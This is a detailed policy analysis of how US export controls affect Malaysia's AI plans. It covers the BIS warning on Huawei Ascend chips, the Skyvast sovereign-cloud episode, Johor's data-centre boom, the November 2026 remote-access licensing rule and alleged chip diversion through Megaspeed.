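Within days, China called the guidance "unilateral bullying" and urged BIS to withdraw it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). The timing made the dispute worse, because the two countries had just agreed in Geneva to suspend most of their new tariffs on each other. The Japan Times reported that China accused the Trump administration of undermining the Geneva talks.

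On May 21, 2025, China's Commerce Ministry warned that any organization or person who carried out the American measures, or helped to, might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Under that 2021 law, China can freeze assets, refuse visas and ban transactions, and Chinese companies can sue those who harm them by applying foreign sanctions. TM could face a legal risk in China if it rejected Huawei's bid and gave the American guidance as the reason. It could avoid most of that risk by giving a different reason, such as price or performance. This gives Malaysian officials a motive to say little in public about why they choose any supplier.

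The legal objection is that states normally regulate what happens on their own territory and what their own citizens and companies do. When a Malaysian company installs a Chinese chip in Malaysia, the company is not American and the installation is not on US territory. The European Community raised a similar objection in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to help build a Soviet gas pipeline. It argued that goods and technology have no nationality. Britain ordered several companies to honor their contracts, and Reagan lifted the restrictions within months.

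In the guidance, BIS based its authority on the American software and machines used to produce the chips, so it claimed that authority wherever the chips are used. A factory that buys American equipment can expect conditions on what it makes, and a buyer who ignores those conditions helps the factory profit from breaking them. This argument is reasonable for SMIC or Huawei, which dealt in the restricted technology. It is weaker for TM, which would have made no promise to anyone in the United States. Lichtenbaum, who doesn't oppose the controls, urged BIS to publish its legal reasoning if it meant to keep its broad interpretation.

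Malaysia lacks the advantage Europe had in 1982, when European governments acted together and the United States needed them as allies. Malaysia has a respectable legal objection, but the practical result depends on how much each side is willing to lose.

### The Skyvast episode

Malaysia's first public plan for a national system on Ascend chips came from Skyvast, a private company that signed a memorandum with Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary in April 2025 to promote a "sovereign AI cloud." Malay Mail (2025) reported that the two companies planned to use Ascend chips and Huawei servers and networking equipment, and that Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo watched the exchange of documents. The Digital Ministry also mentioned the Ascend chips in its press release, as Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia’s MITI says govt not involved in AI project* later pointed out.

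The launch took place on May 19, six days after BIS issued its guidance. According to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs*, Skyvast began with a single server containing eight Ascend chips, and the early users included the Prime Minister's Office and the Communications Ministry.

Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching made the launch sound much bigger, calling it "a national declaration" and the system "a strategic national asset," according to The Vibes' *Malaysia launches strategic AI infrastructure with global ambition* (2025). She also described a plan to install 3,000 chips by 2026. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* put the chip budget at $60 million. That comes to $20,000 per unit, a plausible price for one accelerator but far too low for an eight-chip server, so the "3,000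 units" in some reports were probably single chips.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, soon responded to the speech on X, writing that "the full Chinese stack is here," meaning that China was now exporting the chips, the servers and the AI model together. On May 20 Teo's office told Bloomberg that it was retracting her remarks about Huawei, and gave no reason. According to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025), a Huawei representative said that the company had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any.

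Huawei's statement doesn't contradict the report of a working server. Skyvast's machine carried another brand, AlterMatic, and a Chinese partner, Leadyo, was involved in the project. Skyvast could have obtained Ascend chips without buying them from Huawei. The launch publicity may also have been wrong about the hardware.

On May 21, MITI described the project as "privately driven" in *AI-Powered Government Infrastructure Must Go Through Appropriate Due Diligence* (2025). It said any such system for the government would first need legal, operational and reputational checks. The ministry promised full compliance with "all applicable export control laws," which left open whether the American rule applied in Malaysia. It also reaffirmed Malaysia's right to make its own policies.

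The order of events suggests that the guidance alone had little effect. Teo gave her speech almost a week after BIS published the guidance, so her ministry either had not noticed the warning or did not think it mattered. The government retreated only after the White House paid attention. Malaysia was also negotiating over American tariffs at the time, which gave it a reason to avoid a quarrel whatever it thought of the law.

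But nobody in the government has said that American pressure caused the retraction. Teo may have presented a private venture as a state program, in which case the correction was needed anyway. Skyvast's project was also much smaller and less official than the 2 billion ringgit plan, so it is a poor guide to what the government would do after a proper tender and a year of preparation.

### Has BIS enforced the warning?

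As of December 5, 2026, there is no public record of BIS punishing a foreign company or government for using Ascend chips. BIS has announced no case against Skyvast, although news reports described the company's eight-chip server in detail. BIS may have decided that one server wasn't worth pursuing, or settled the matter privately.

BIS has not publicly withdrawn the guidance either. Its largest recent change to the chip controls, a November 2026 rule, concerns American chips and remote access to them. BIS (2026) did not mention Ascend chips or the earlier guidance when it announced the rule. In September, Stan (2026) still treated the 2025 warning as current in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*.

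In Egypt, Washington responded to Huawei mainly by competing with it. According to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), Huawei's bid included 2,008 Ascend chips, 1,408 of them the newer 950DT model, and the State Department sought a counteroffer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Lee's *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026) treated the outcome as an American win. US officials may also have made legal threats in private, but unlike a prosecution, a counteroffer gives the buyer a working system and doesn't require a court to accept BIS's view of its own jurisdiction.

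## How far does Johor's data-center boom depend on US chips and Chinese customers?

Malaysia's commercial data centers need far more American chips than the sovereign AI project does. Half the project's budget might buy Nvidia systems that use about 12 megawatts of power, while data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, already have about 1,110 megawatts of capacity. The AI part of that industry could not grow as planned without American AI chips. Chinese companies are major customers, but no reliable public figure exists for their share.

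### Why companies built in Johor

Singapore is a business center where many undersea internet cables come ashore, but it has little spare land and imports almost all its fuel. In 2019 its government paused new data centers to review their use of land, water and energy. It began accepting a few applications again in 2022. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters story, estimates that Johor gained $35 billion from the pause.

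A company that couldn't build a data center in Singapore could serve customers there from one in Johor. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal needs only half a millisecond to cover 50 kilometers and return. Users would not notice this delay. Delay matters even less for training an AI model, because nobody is waiting for an answer.

Land and power were cheaper in Johor too. Data centers also need water for cooling, and Johor's rivers supply enough that the state has sold water to Singapore for decades. The state and federal governments both welcomed investors, as the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), the federal agency that promotes and approves investment, emphasizes in *Johor emerges as data centre hub powerhouse in Southeast Asia* (2024). Under a federal scheme announced for 2022, some companies that build digital infrastructure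 could offset their capital spending against taxable income for up to 10 years. A company that spends billions on buildings and servers might then pay little income tax for much of that time.

Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, also describes Southeast Asia's professed political neutrality as part of its appeal, because American computing could meet Chinese demand there.

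### How much is operating?

The industry measures data centers in megawatts because the power supply limits how many computers a building can run. Johor's capacity grew from 10 megawatts in 2021 to 1,110 in 2026, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank cited in Mustaffa (2026), *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries*. That makes Johor the third-largest market in Asia-Pacific, after Tokyo and Singapore.

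Much more is planned. The table combines the state government's May 2026 count of projects with estimates for the first half of the year by another consultancy, Cushman & Wakefield. EconoTimes' *Johor Homeowner Raises Resale Concern Over Nearby Data-Center Work* (2026) reports both.

| Stage in Johor | Projects | Capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 20 | 1,110 |
| Under construction | 8 | 602 |
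| Approved or planned | 37 | 3,088 |
| Total | 65 | 4,800 |

The two columns come from different lists, so the 37 projects may not match the 3,088 megawatts exactly. Still, less than a quarter of the total capacity was operating. The 20 operating projects used about 920 megawatts of electricity in March. JLL, a third consultancy, expects Johor to reach 7,000 megawatts if companies complete everything they have planned, according to AsiaOne.

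MIDA reported in June 2024 that nine completed projects in Johor had almost 1,280 megawatts of capacity, more than the whole state had operating two years later. The 2024 figure probably counted the full capacity planned for each site, including halls that companies had not yet built or filled.

### What are the 117 data centers?

Citing Johari Ghani, the minister of investment, trade and industry, Mustaffa (2026) wrote in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia has 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. But The Star's *Govt to ensure power demands of data centres do not affect other* (2026) gives the same number for data centers "approved nationwide."

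The Star's description must be the right one, because the energy ministry expects the whole country to need only 22,500 megawatts in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026), and data centers can't already be using more than that. Johor also has close to 80% of Malaysia's operating capacity, as Yip reported in *Data centres at the core of Johor’s digital economy push*, and the state counts only 20 operating projects.

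The 117 are therefore approved projects, many of which do not exist yet. The 23,500 megawatts is probably what they would draw if companies built all of them to full size and ran them at their limit. Three other figures show how far away that is:

- **Expected use in 2026:** Data centers in Peninsular Malaysia, where Johor is, will use 10,544 gigawatt-hours, according to Ahmad Tarmizi (2026), *Lonjakan pusat data dorong pelaburan solar RM93 bilion*. That is an average of 1,200 megawatts, about a twentieth of the 23,500.
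- **Forecast for 2030:** Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof told parliament that the sector's maximum demand would reach 8,390 megawatts.
- **Approved supply:** Projects had approval for 12,300 megawatts by August 2026, Fadillah said in The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026).

### What the investment figures measure

MIDA approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in 86 data-center and cloud-computing projects in the first nine months of 2026. That was 35.2% of all the investment it approved, according to Mustaffa. The first quarter accounted for 34.6 billion ringgit, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*. That is 28% of the nine-month total, so the pace rose only somewhat later in the period.

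Approved investment is what companies say they will spend when they get permission for a project. They may spend it over many years, or not at all. Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion* reports a written answer from MITI to parliament about 60 projects worth 368 billion ringgit, approved in Peninsular Malaysia since 2025. By November 1, 2026, four were operating, 13 were under construction, and 43 were still plans.

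Even the money that companies do spend may not stay in Malaysia. A data center with 100 megawatts available for Nvidia's 72-chip systems could run about 690 of them, which would cost about $2.1 billion at the 2025 estimate of $3 million each. The building and its power and cooling equipment would cost about $1 billion, using a common rule of thumb of $10 million per megawatt. About two-thirds of the investment would therefore pay for imported computers.

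The official totals are also hard to reconcile. The 117 approved projects are worth 385.7 billion ringgit, or about $95 billion, which may be the basis for CNA's figure of nearly $100 billion since 2021. But if MITI's 60 recent projects account for 368 billion ringgit of that, the other 57 are worth only 17 billion, or about $4 billion. That is implausible, because Fortune (2025) reported more than $10 billion of data center investment in 2023 and three times as much in 2024.

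The Digital Ministry said in October that a government task force had approved 27 projects since February 2025 (The Star, *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force, says Digital*, 2026), fewer than half of MITI's 60. The ministries may be counting different stages of approval. The totals show that the boom is very large, but they are too inconsistent for precise comparisons.

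### American companies and Nvidia's partnership with YTL

Amazon and Microsoft have invested in Johor, according to AsiaOne. Microsoft opened its first Malaysian cloud region, a group of linked data centers, near Kuala Lumpur in May 2025. Microsoft has announced another in Johor Bahru, the state capital, but TechRepublic found no opening date. The Straits Times lists Oracle among Malaysia's large investors and reports that Google plans to spend $15 billion in the country. Some of this investment is outside Johor, so American companies' presence in Malaysia doesn't depend on Johor alone.

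Nvidia's main Malaysian partner is YTL Power, whose head met Anwar and Jensen Huang in 2025. In December 2023 they announced a plan for AI data centers in Johor worth 20 billion ringgit, ten times the budget of the sovereign AI project. Nvidia supplies accelerators and software, and YTL owns the site and rents out the computing. DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) lists YTL's data center park in Kulai as one of the state's main clusters. YTL has also developed a Malay-language model, ILMU, so Malaysia already has a locally owned AI business built on Nvidia chips.

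YTL also works with Chinese companies. In 2022 it agreed to develop 168 megawatts of data center capacity in the same park with GDS, a large Chinese operator.

### Chinese operators and tenants

GDS's international business became DayOne, a separate company headquartered in Singapore. In October 2026 seven banks lent DayOne another 15 billion ringgit for Johor, doubling its financing there to 30 billion, according to Hsiao (2026), *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion as billings pass*. The deal came a month before the US announced its new chip rule.

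Chinese internet companies are also expanding in Johor. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, said in 2024 it would spend 1.5 billion ringgit to enlarge its data centers there, as part of a larger AI investment in Malaysia. Alibaba has also invested in the state. In August 2026 Tencent announced its first Malaysian cloud region, with up to three sites in Johor, as Tanner reported in *Tencent Cloud gearing up to launch first cloud region in Malaysia*. Tencent said it would serve businesses in Malaysia, so not all Chinese investment is meant for users in China.

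The company that owns a data center may not be the one using its computers. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that ByteDance was a major customer of Oracle's cloud in Johor. Such a data center would appear in the statistics as American investment, although much of its income came from a Chinese company.

### How one building can run American chips for Chinese users

A data center can involve several companies. A developer builds it, arranges the power and cooling, and leases out space. A cloud company installs its own servers there and rents them to customers over the internet. The developer might be from Singapore, the cloud company American and the customer Chinese.

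The customer sends its software and data to the servers, runs its calculations and downloads the results, so the chips never leave Malaysia. If a dataset is too large to upload quickly, someone can carry it there. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips.

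This arrangement grew because US controls focused on who received the chips. Chinese companies could not import the most advanced ones, and from 2023 their foreign subsidiaries needed licenses to receive them. A Chinese company could still rent them from an owner based elsewhere. In November 2026 the US government extended its license requirement to large-scale remote access by Chinese companies.

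### Could Johor manage without American chips?

Many of Johor's data centers run ordinary websites, payment systems, online shops and social media on general-purpose processors, so they don't need accelerators. Most of those processors are also American designs, but the AI chip rules don't cover them.

The newest AI data centers have few alternatives to US chips. Outside China, Nvidia's chips compete mainly with other American ones, including AMD's and those that Google and Amazon design for their own clouds. Huawei could supply the sovereign AI project, but it would struggle to supply all of Johor. Filling the 602 megawatts under construction with Huawei's 384-chip systems, which use about 560 kilowatts each, would take about 410,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is more than two-thirds of the 600,000 that Huawei planned to make in 2026, and Chinese customers want those chips too. Buyers would also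 face the US warning about using them.

### How large is the Chinese share?

The only available estimate comes from a Shanghai-based source who once managed a Malaysian data center project. The source told Mustaffa that operators in Southeast Asia may have reserved large amounts of electricity for future AI demand, half of it meant for Chinese clients. The source also said that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen" because of the US rules.

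Mustaffa did not name the source, who gave no data. The estimate covers future capacity across the whole region, so it doesn't mean that Chinese customers use half of Johor's operating data centers. Operators also have a reason to reserve more power than they need. According to the source, the profit from securing a low price early can exceed the penalty for not using the electricity.

Malaysian analysts agree that Chinese demand matters but don't put a number on it. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reported that the US rule could expose weaknesses in projects that rely on Chinese demand, in an industry that already faced questions about financing and returns. The risk is greatest for planned data centers that need both American accelerators and Chinese tenants. A data center that already hosts online shops or social media is much safer, even if its customers are Chinese.

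### What Malaysia gains

The government's economic case depends partly on jobs. MITI counted 8,435 jobs created in the data center industry by November 2026. An article on Reuters' site, promotional in tone, attributes more than 105,000 jobs to digital investment since 2021, but that figure includes software and other digital work.

Most data-center jobs end when construction does. MITI estimates, as reported by Astro Awani, that a 200-megawatt project employs 1,600 to 2,400 people on site at a time during 18 to 36 months of construction. Afterwards it needs 200 to 400 permanent staff, or one to two per megawatt. At that rate, Johor's 1,110 operating megawatts would support about 1,100 to 2,200 permanent jobs on site.

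The Digital Ministry's 27 projects should create 4,053 permanent jobs, 3,523 of them high-skilled, according to Sumali (2026), *Pelaburan pusat data RM225.97 bilion dijangka jana 4,053 pekerjaan*. That is about 56 million ringgit of investment per job. In Malaysiakini's *Number of data centre jobs not proportional to announced investment value* (2026), a government minister acknowledged that the jobs were few relative to the investment but noted that most were high-skilled.

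Malaysia also earns money from selling land, electricity and construction work. Tax revenue is harder to judge, because the incentives that attracted investors can reduce their income tax for years. Ng Sze Han, the official responsible for investment in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, told Reuters that data centers had "delivered limited spillover to the local economy." Selangor now wants 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems.

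Malaysian businesses can rent computing from clouds in their own country, with shorter delays and local storage for their data. But they can't use the accelerators in a local data center if a foreign company has leased them all. YTL's service and the planned sovereign cloud are more direct ways for Malaysia to get AI computing.

### Power, water and local opposition

The energy ministry expects data centers to use 11% of Malaysia's power in 2027 and 21% in 2050, according to The Straits Times. National demand would grow from 22,500 to 49,800 megawatts over that period. By these figures, data centers would cause roughly 30% of the growth, so the article's headline that they will double demand is an exaggeration. But Fadillah's forecast of 8,390 megawatts by 2030 implies much faster growth in the next few years.

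The pressure on Johor is greater than on the country as a whole. The research company Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to take 40% of the state's electricity by 2035, as Noor Baharin (2026) reported in *Johor's data centres could consume 40% electricity demand by 2035, says WoodMac*. Its analyst Alvin Tan said the main issue was where power was available. A country can have enough power stations and still lack the lines to bring electricity to a cluster of data centers.

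Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50-megawatt data center uses as much electricity as 22,000 households and as much water as 2,200. At that ratio, Johor's operating data centers would use as much electricity as about 490,000 households and as much water as 49,000. Water use varies with the cooling method. In late 2025, Johor banned two types of data center that could need up to 50 million liters a day. The Chinese operator ZDATA told Reuters that it used only treated wastewater.

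Climate campaigners object to the sources of the data centers' electricity. *Malaysia's gas-guzzling data centre boom clashes with its clean energy goals* (Daniele, 2026) describes growing reliance on gas-fired power. Aliran's *Data centres are driving up Malaysia's emissions* (2026) presents a map of 66 sites and criticizes their emissions and closeness to homes. According to Ahmad Tarmizi, meeting the sector's demand by 2035 could require up to 93 billion ringgit of new solar capacity.

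Residents near the sites mostly complain about more immediate problems. In February 2026 about 50 people attended a meeting in Gelang Patah, in southern Johor, and raised concerns about the dust and working hours at a construction site. AsiaOne described protests over a data center complex in the area as the first of their kind in Malaysia. Other residents have complained about humming, heat and new pylons.

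Some homeowners worry that data centers will lower their property values. One woman put her new house up for sale after work began nearby on a 64-megawatt data center owned by a joint venture between TM and Singapore's Singtel. She received only two inquiries, but the data center may not be the reason, because Johor already had more than 14,000 completed homes and serviced apartments that developers could not sell.

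The government says it can control these problems. In The Star's *Government to approve data centre projects only if energy, water supply are* (2026), MITI promised to check that residents and local industries would have enough energy and water. Anwar defended the rules again in November, in The Star's *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Anwar* (2026). The government is also separating data centers' electricity requirements from those of other industries, so that existing businesses don't lose supply.

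But Johari, whose ministry made the promise about water, told parliament in October that some projects had won approval without enough attention to the available supply. He warned state governments not to commit too much water to data centres (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). Better checks on new projects won't solve the problem for projects already approved.

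The critics have a strong argument that data centers create few permanent jobs for the power they use. Their case is weaker where they assume every approved project will be built. Yet even unbuilt projects can be costly, because Johor's power and water companies have brought forward upgrades planned for 2030 or 2035. If Chinese tenants or American chips don't arrive, Malaysia could be left with expensive infrastructure and too few customers to pay for it.

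## How can Washington restrict Malaysia's supply of US chips?

Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a US license to send advanced American AI chips to most companies in Malaysia. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but TM isn't one of them, so the sovereign AI project would probably need a license for new Nvidia chips. The same rule requires data centers anywhere in the world to get a license before renting Chinese companies more than a modest amount of computing power from American chips.

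### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the November 2026 rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses to export advanced chips to almost every country. Malaysia was among about 120 countries that would each have had a quota of roughly 790 million TPP, the US measure of computing power, through 2027. That equals about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 20,000 of its newer B200s. Some shipments would not have counted toward the quota, including small orders and those to approved American cloud companies. But the quota would have been small compared with Malaysia's data center construction. In Nvidia's 72-chip systems, 20,000 B200s would use about 40 megawatts, and Johor had 602 megawatts of data centers under construction in 2026.

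The quota never took effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the industry and US partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

After the announcement, some exporters asked whether an older license requirement still applied. Since November 2023, they had needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed part of this requirement, which raised the question of whether it had lapsed with the rest of the rule. On May 31, 2026, BIS replied in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied, so exporters still needed a license to send the chips to a Chinese company's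 Malaysian subsidiary. BIS did let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they already had "until further notice."

Chinese companies could still rent access to US chips over a network, because BIS had decided in 2009 that selling computing this way was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS confirmed this view in 2014. The November rule ends that freedom for large amounts of computing.

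The new rule is an "interim final rule," which means that it already applies even though BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The decision seems to have come from above BIS, which has to enforce the rule.

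### What the November rule requires

BIS's text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), creates two license requirements that work separately.

| | Chips sent to certain countries | Computing for Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Worldwide |
| What needs a license | Shipping advanced chips to the country or transferring them within it | Supplying advanced chips to a data center that will serve Chinese companies |
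| Minimum amount | None | More than 12,000,000 TPP in total |
| Main exemption | US-headquartered companies, with reporting | Commercial recommendation systems |

BIS chose the five countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The exemption for US companies includes their subsidiaries abroad and, according to Stan, depends on monthly reports. Transfers within Malaysia also need a license, so a US company cannot import chips under the exemption and then freely pass them to a Malaysian company.

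The worldwide requirement covers companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, as well as Macau. American cloud companies get no general exemption. Oracle could bring chips into Johor for its own cloud without a license, but it would need one if it knew the chips would provide ByteDance with computing above the threshold.

Several provisions make the worldwide requirement harder to avoid:

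- **Ownership:** Suppliers and data centers have to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control.
- **Linked sites:** Data centers that share work over a network count as one, Morrison Foerster explains, so an operator can't simply divide a large Chinese customer between neighboring buildings.
- **Later changes:** An operator that first uses its chips for Malaysian customers needs a license before switching them to large-scale work for Chinese ones.
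- **Existing services:** A data center that was already above the threshold must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions."

BIS will consider applications case by case, so it could approve some. Operators who apply on time could still miss the 90-day limit, because the rule requires them to have the license by then and BIS controls how quickly it decides.

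BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products to show each user, because it does not consider them a comparable security threat. The exemption matters in Johor, where ByteDance and other Chinese internet companies have data centers. ByteDance could keep using American chips to choose TikTok videos, but it would need a license to train a large language model on those chips. The chips can do both jobs, so an operator will need some way to check what its customer is running.

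BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. Washington may restrict imports from such a country, add license requirements or downgrade its status under US export rules. It could also put companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List. These are options for the future, and BIS has not accused Malaysia's government of tolerating evasion. Import restrictions would hurt even Malaysian exporters that have nothing to do with data centers.

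### How many chips reach the threshold?

An Nvidia H100, the chip on which many companies trained their models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The B200 scores about 40,000, so 300 of them reach the threshold. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, scores about 140,000 based on its advertised training speed of 35,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers.

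| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 300 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

An operator could rent four 72-chip B200 systems to Chinese customers and stay just below the limit, but a fifth system would exceed it. The four would cost about $12 million at 2025 prices and use less than 0.6 megawatts, about a thousandth of the capacity under construction in Johor. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives had rented about 300 servers. If each server contained eight H100s, the engineers were using three times the new limit.

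A customer just below the threshold could still train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion pieces of text in about eight months, under the same assumptions used for Huawei's 384-chip system. Leading developers use far more computing than that and would not want to wait so long, so the limit will hurt companies like Alibaba and ByteDance much more than a Chinese university or start-up.

BIS set the limit as an amount of computing power, so the number of chips allowed falls with each new generation. Unless BIS raises it, two cabinets of future chips could exceed the limit for a Chinese customer.

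### Would TM need a license for Nvidia chips?

Washington appears able to restrict TM's supply of US chips, because TM has its headquarters in Kuala Lumpur and no American parent, and the requirement for Malaysia has no minimum amount. This is an inference from the rule, since BIS has not publicly discussed TM or the sovereign AI project. The limit on serving Chinese companies shouldn't matter, since the project would serve the Malaysian government.

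The 82 Nvidia systems that half the budget might buy would need permission, and so would new Nvidia chips for TM's commercial AI service or YTL's much larger one. TM can keep using its existing chips for Malaysian customers.

Because of the American exemption, the easiest way to get Nvidia chips into Malaysia is now to let an American company import and run them. But that could make the files subject to the CLOUD Act. If TM owns and runs the machines instead, it avoids that problem but needs the license.

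Washington has good reason to grant a license, because it offered $50 million for the cloud on November 18 and it would make little sense to then refuse to let Malaysia buy American chips for it. Malaysia may find the license's conditions harder to accept than the wait. BIS can limit who may use the chips or require a right to inspect them, and Malaysian security officials might not want American inspectors in a building that holds intelligence files.

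### Does the rule strengthen the case for Huawei?

Before November, Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips for Telekom Malaysia's sovereign AI project without Washington's approval. Now American officials must approve the first order and any later expansion, and a future administration could be less friendly. Huawei's chips carry their own legal and supply risks, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't have to approve each delivery.

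The rule makes a Huawei purchase riskier for Malaysia as a whole. BIS could respond to a Huawei contract by delaying licenses for TM and other Malaysian companies, without bringing a case or blacklisting anyone. Malaysia's commercial data centers need far more American chips than the government does. Filling the 602 megawatts under construction in Johor with Nvidia's 72-chip systems would take about 300,000 B200s, roughly 50 times as many as the project might buy, though many of those buildings will hold ordinary servers instead.

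No US official has publicly threatened to restrict Malaysia's supply of US chips over a Huawei purchase. The penalties in the rule are for evasion, and buying Huawei chips for a government cloud would not help a Chinese company get American ones. But Malaysian officials would have to consider the possibility, and restrictions would mostly hurt companies like YTL that had no part in the decision. The rule probably weakens the case for Huawei, because the government would gain a little independence for one small system while putting a much larger industry at risk.

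### Megaspeed and the evidence of diversion

Diversion means moving controlled chips to a user or use that the export rules forbid. Methods include smuggling and lying about a buyer's ownership. Renting chips to Chinese companies was generally legal before November 2026, so their use of chips in Johor does not by itself show diversion.

The most prominent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that split from 7Road, a Chinese game company, in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 because they suspected it of sending restricted chips to buyers in China. The authorities asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on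 an internal "no-sell" list the next month. American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive.

On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It listed three of them under Malaysia: MSFusion, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. BIS will normally refuse licenses to supply them.

BIS said it listed the companies because of a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say in its notice that any diversion had occurred. The American and Singaporean investigations were still open at the time of the listing, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). The claim that Megaspeed sent chips to China therefore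 remains an allegation.

The most specific allegation about Johor also comes from The New York Times, which reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center there (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). BIS listed Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on the same day, but not Alibaba itself or YTL.

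Even if the newspaper's account is right, the arrangement may have been legal, because BIS's earlier opinions appeared to allow a Singaporean company to own chips in Malaysia and rent them to Alibaba. But sending the chips without a license would have been illegal if Alibaba was the real buyer or if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese. The Entity List notice gives "7Road International" as another name for two of the Megaspeed companies, which raises the question of who owns them but doesn't settle it. In the November rule, BIS also makes claims about the legality of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable."

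Megaspeed told The New York Times in 2025 that it followed the law, including US export controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had looked into the matter and had no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products. By then Megaspeed had been on Nvidia's no-sell list for about four months. This suggests Nvidia was more concerned than it said publicly, though its statement could still be true, since a company can drop a customer as a precaution.

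Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. Newsweek reported that he defended Nvidia's own compliance and that a Justice Department official said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

Two other cases involve moving hardware through Malaysia. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers, worth about $390 million in total, had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and Singapore's government did not know whether that was their final destination. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The prosecutors said 400 A100s had reached China.

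Those 400 chips have a combined TPP of about 2 million, a sixth of what a data center can now rent to Chinese companies without a license. There is some public evidence of smuggling through Malaysia, but it is incomplete. The evidence of large-scale renting is much stronger, which helps explain why Washington changed the rule on renting as well as tightening control of shipments.

### How has Malaysia responded?

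On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, announced that anyone sending advanced US-made AI chips out of Malaysia, or through it, needed a Malaysian permit and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. MITI used a general power in the Strategic Trade Act because the chips were not on Malaysia's list of controlled goods, and it began reviewing whether to add them.

The permit covers re-exports, so it can help customs officers stop a server on its way to China, but it leaves a larger gap because it doesn't show who is using a server in Johor. On November 12, 2026, four days before BIS released its rule, Malaysia's trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law would address that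 gap, but to be useful it would need to require operators to report their customers and the customers' owners as well as their chip counts.

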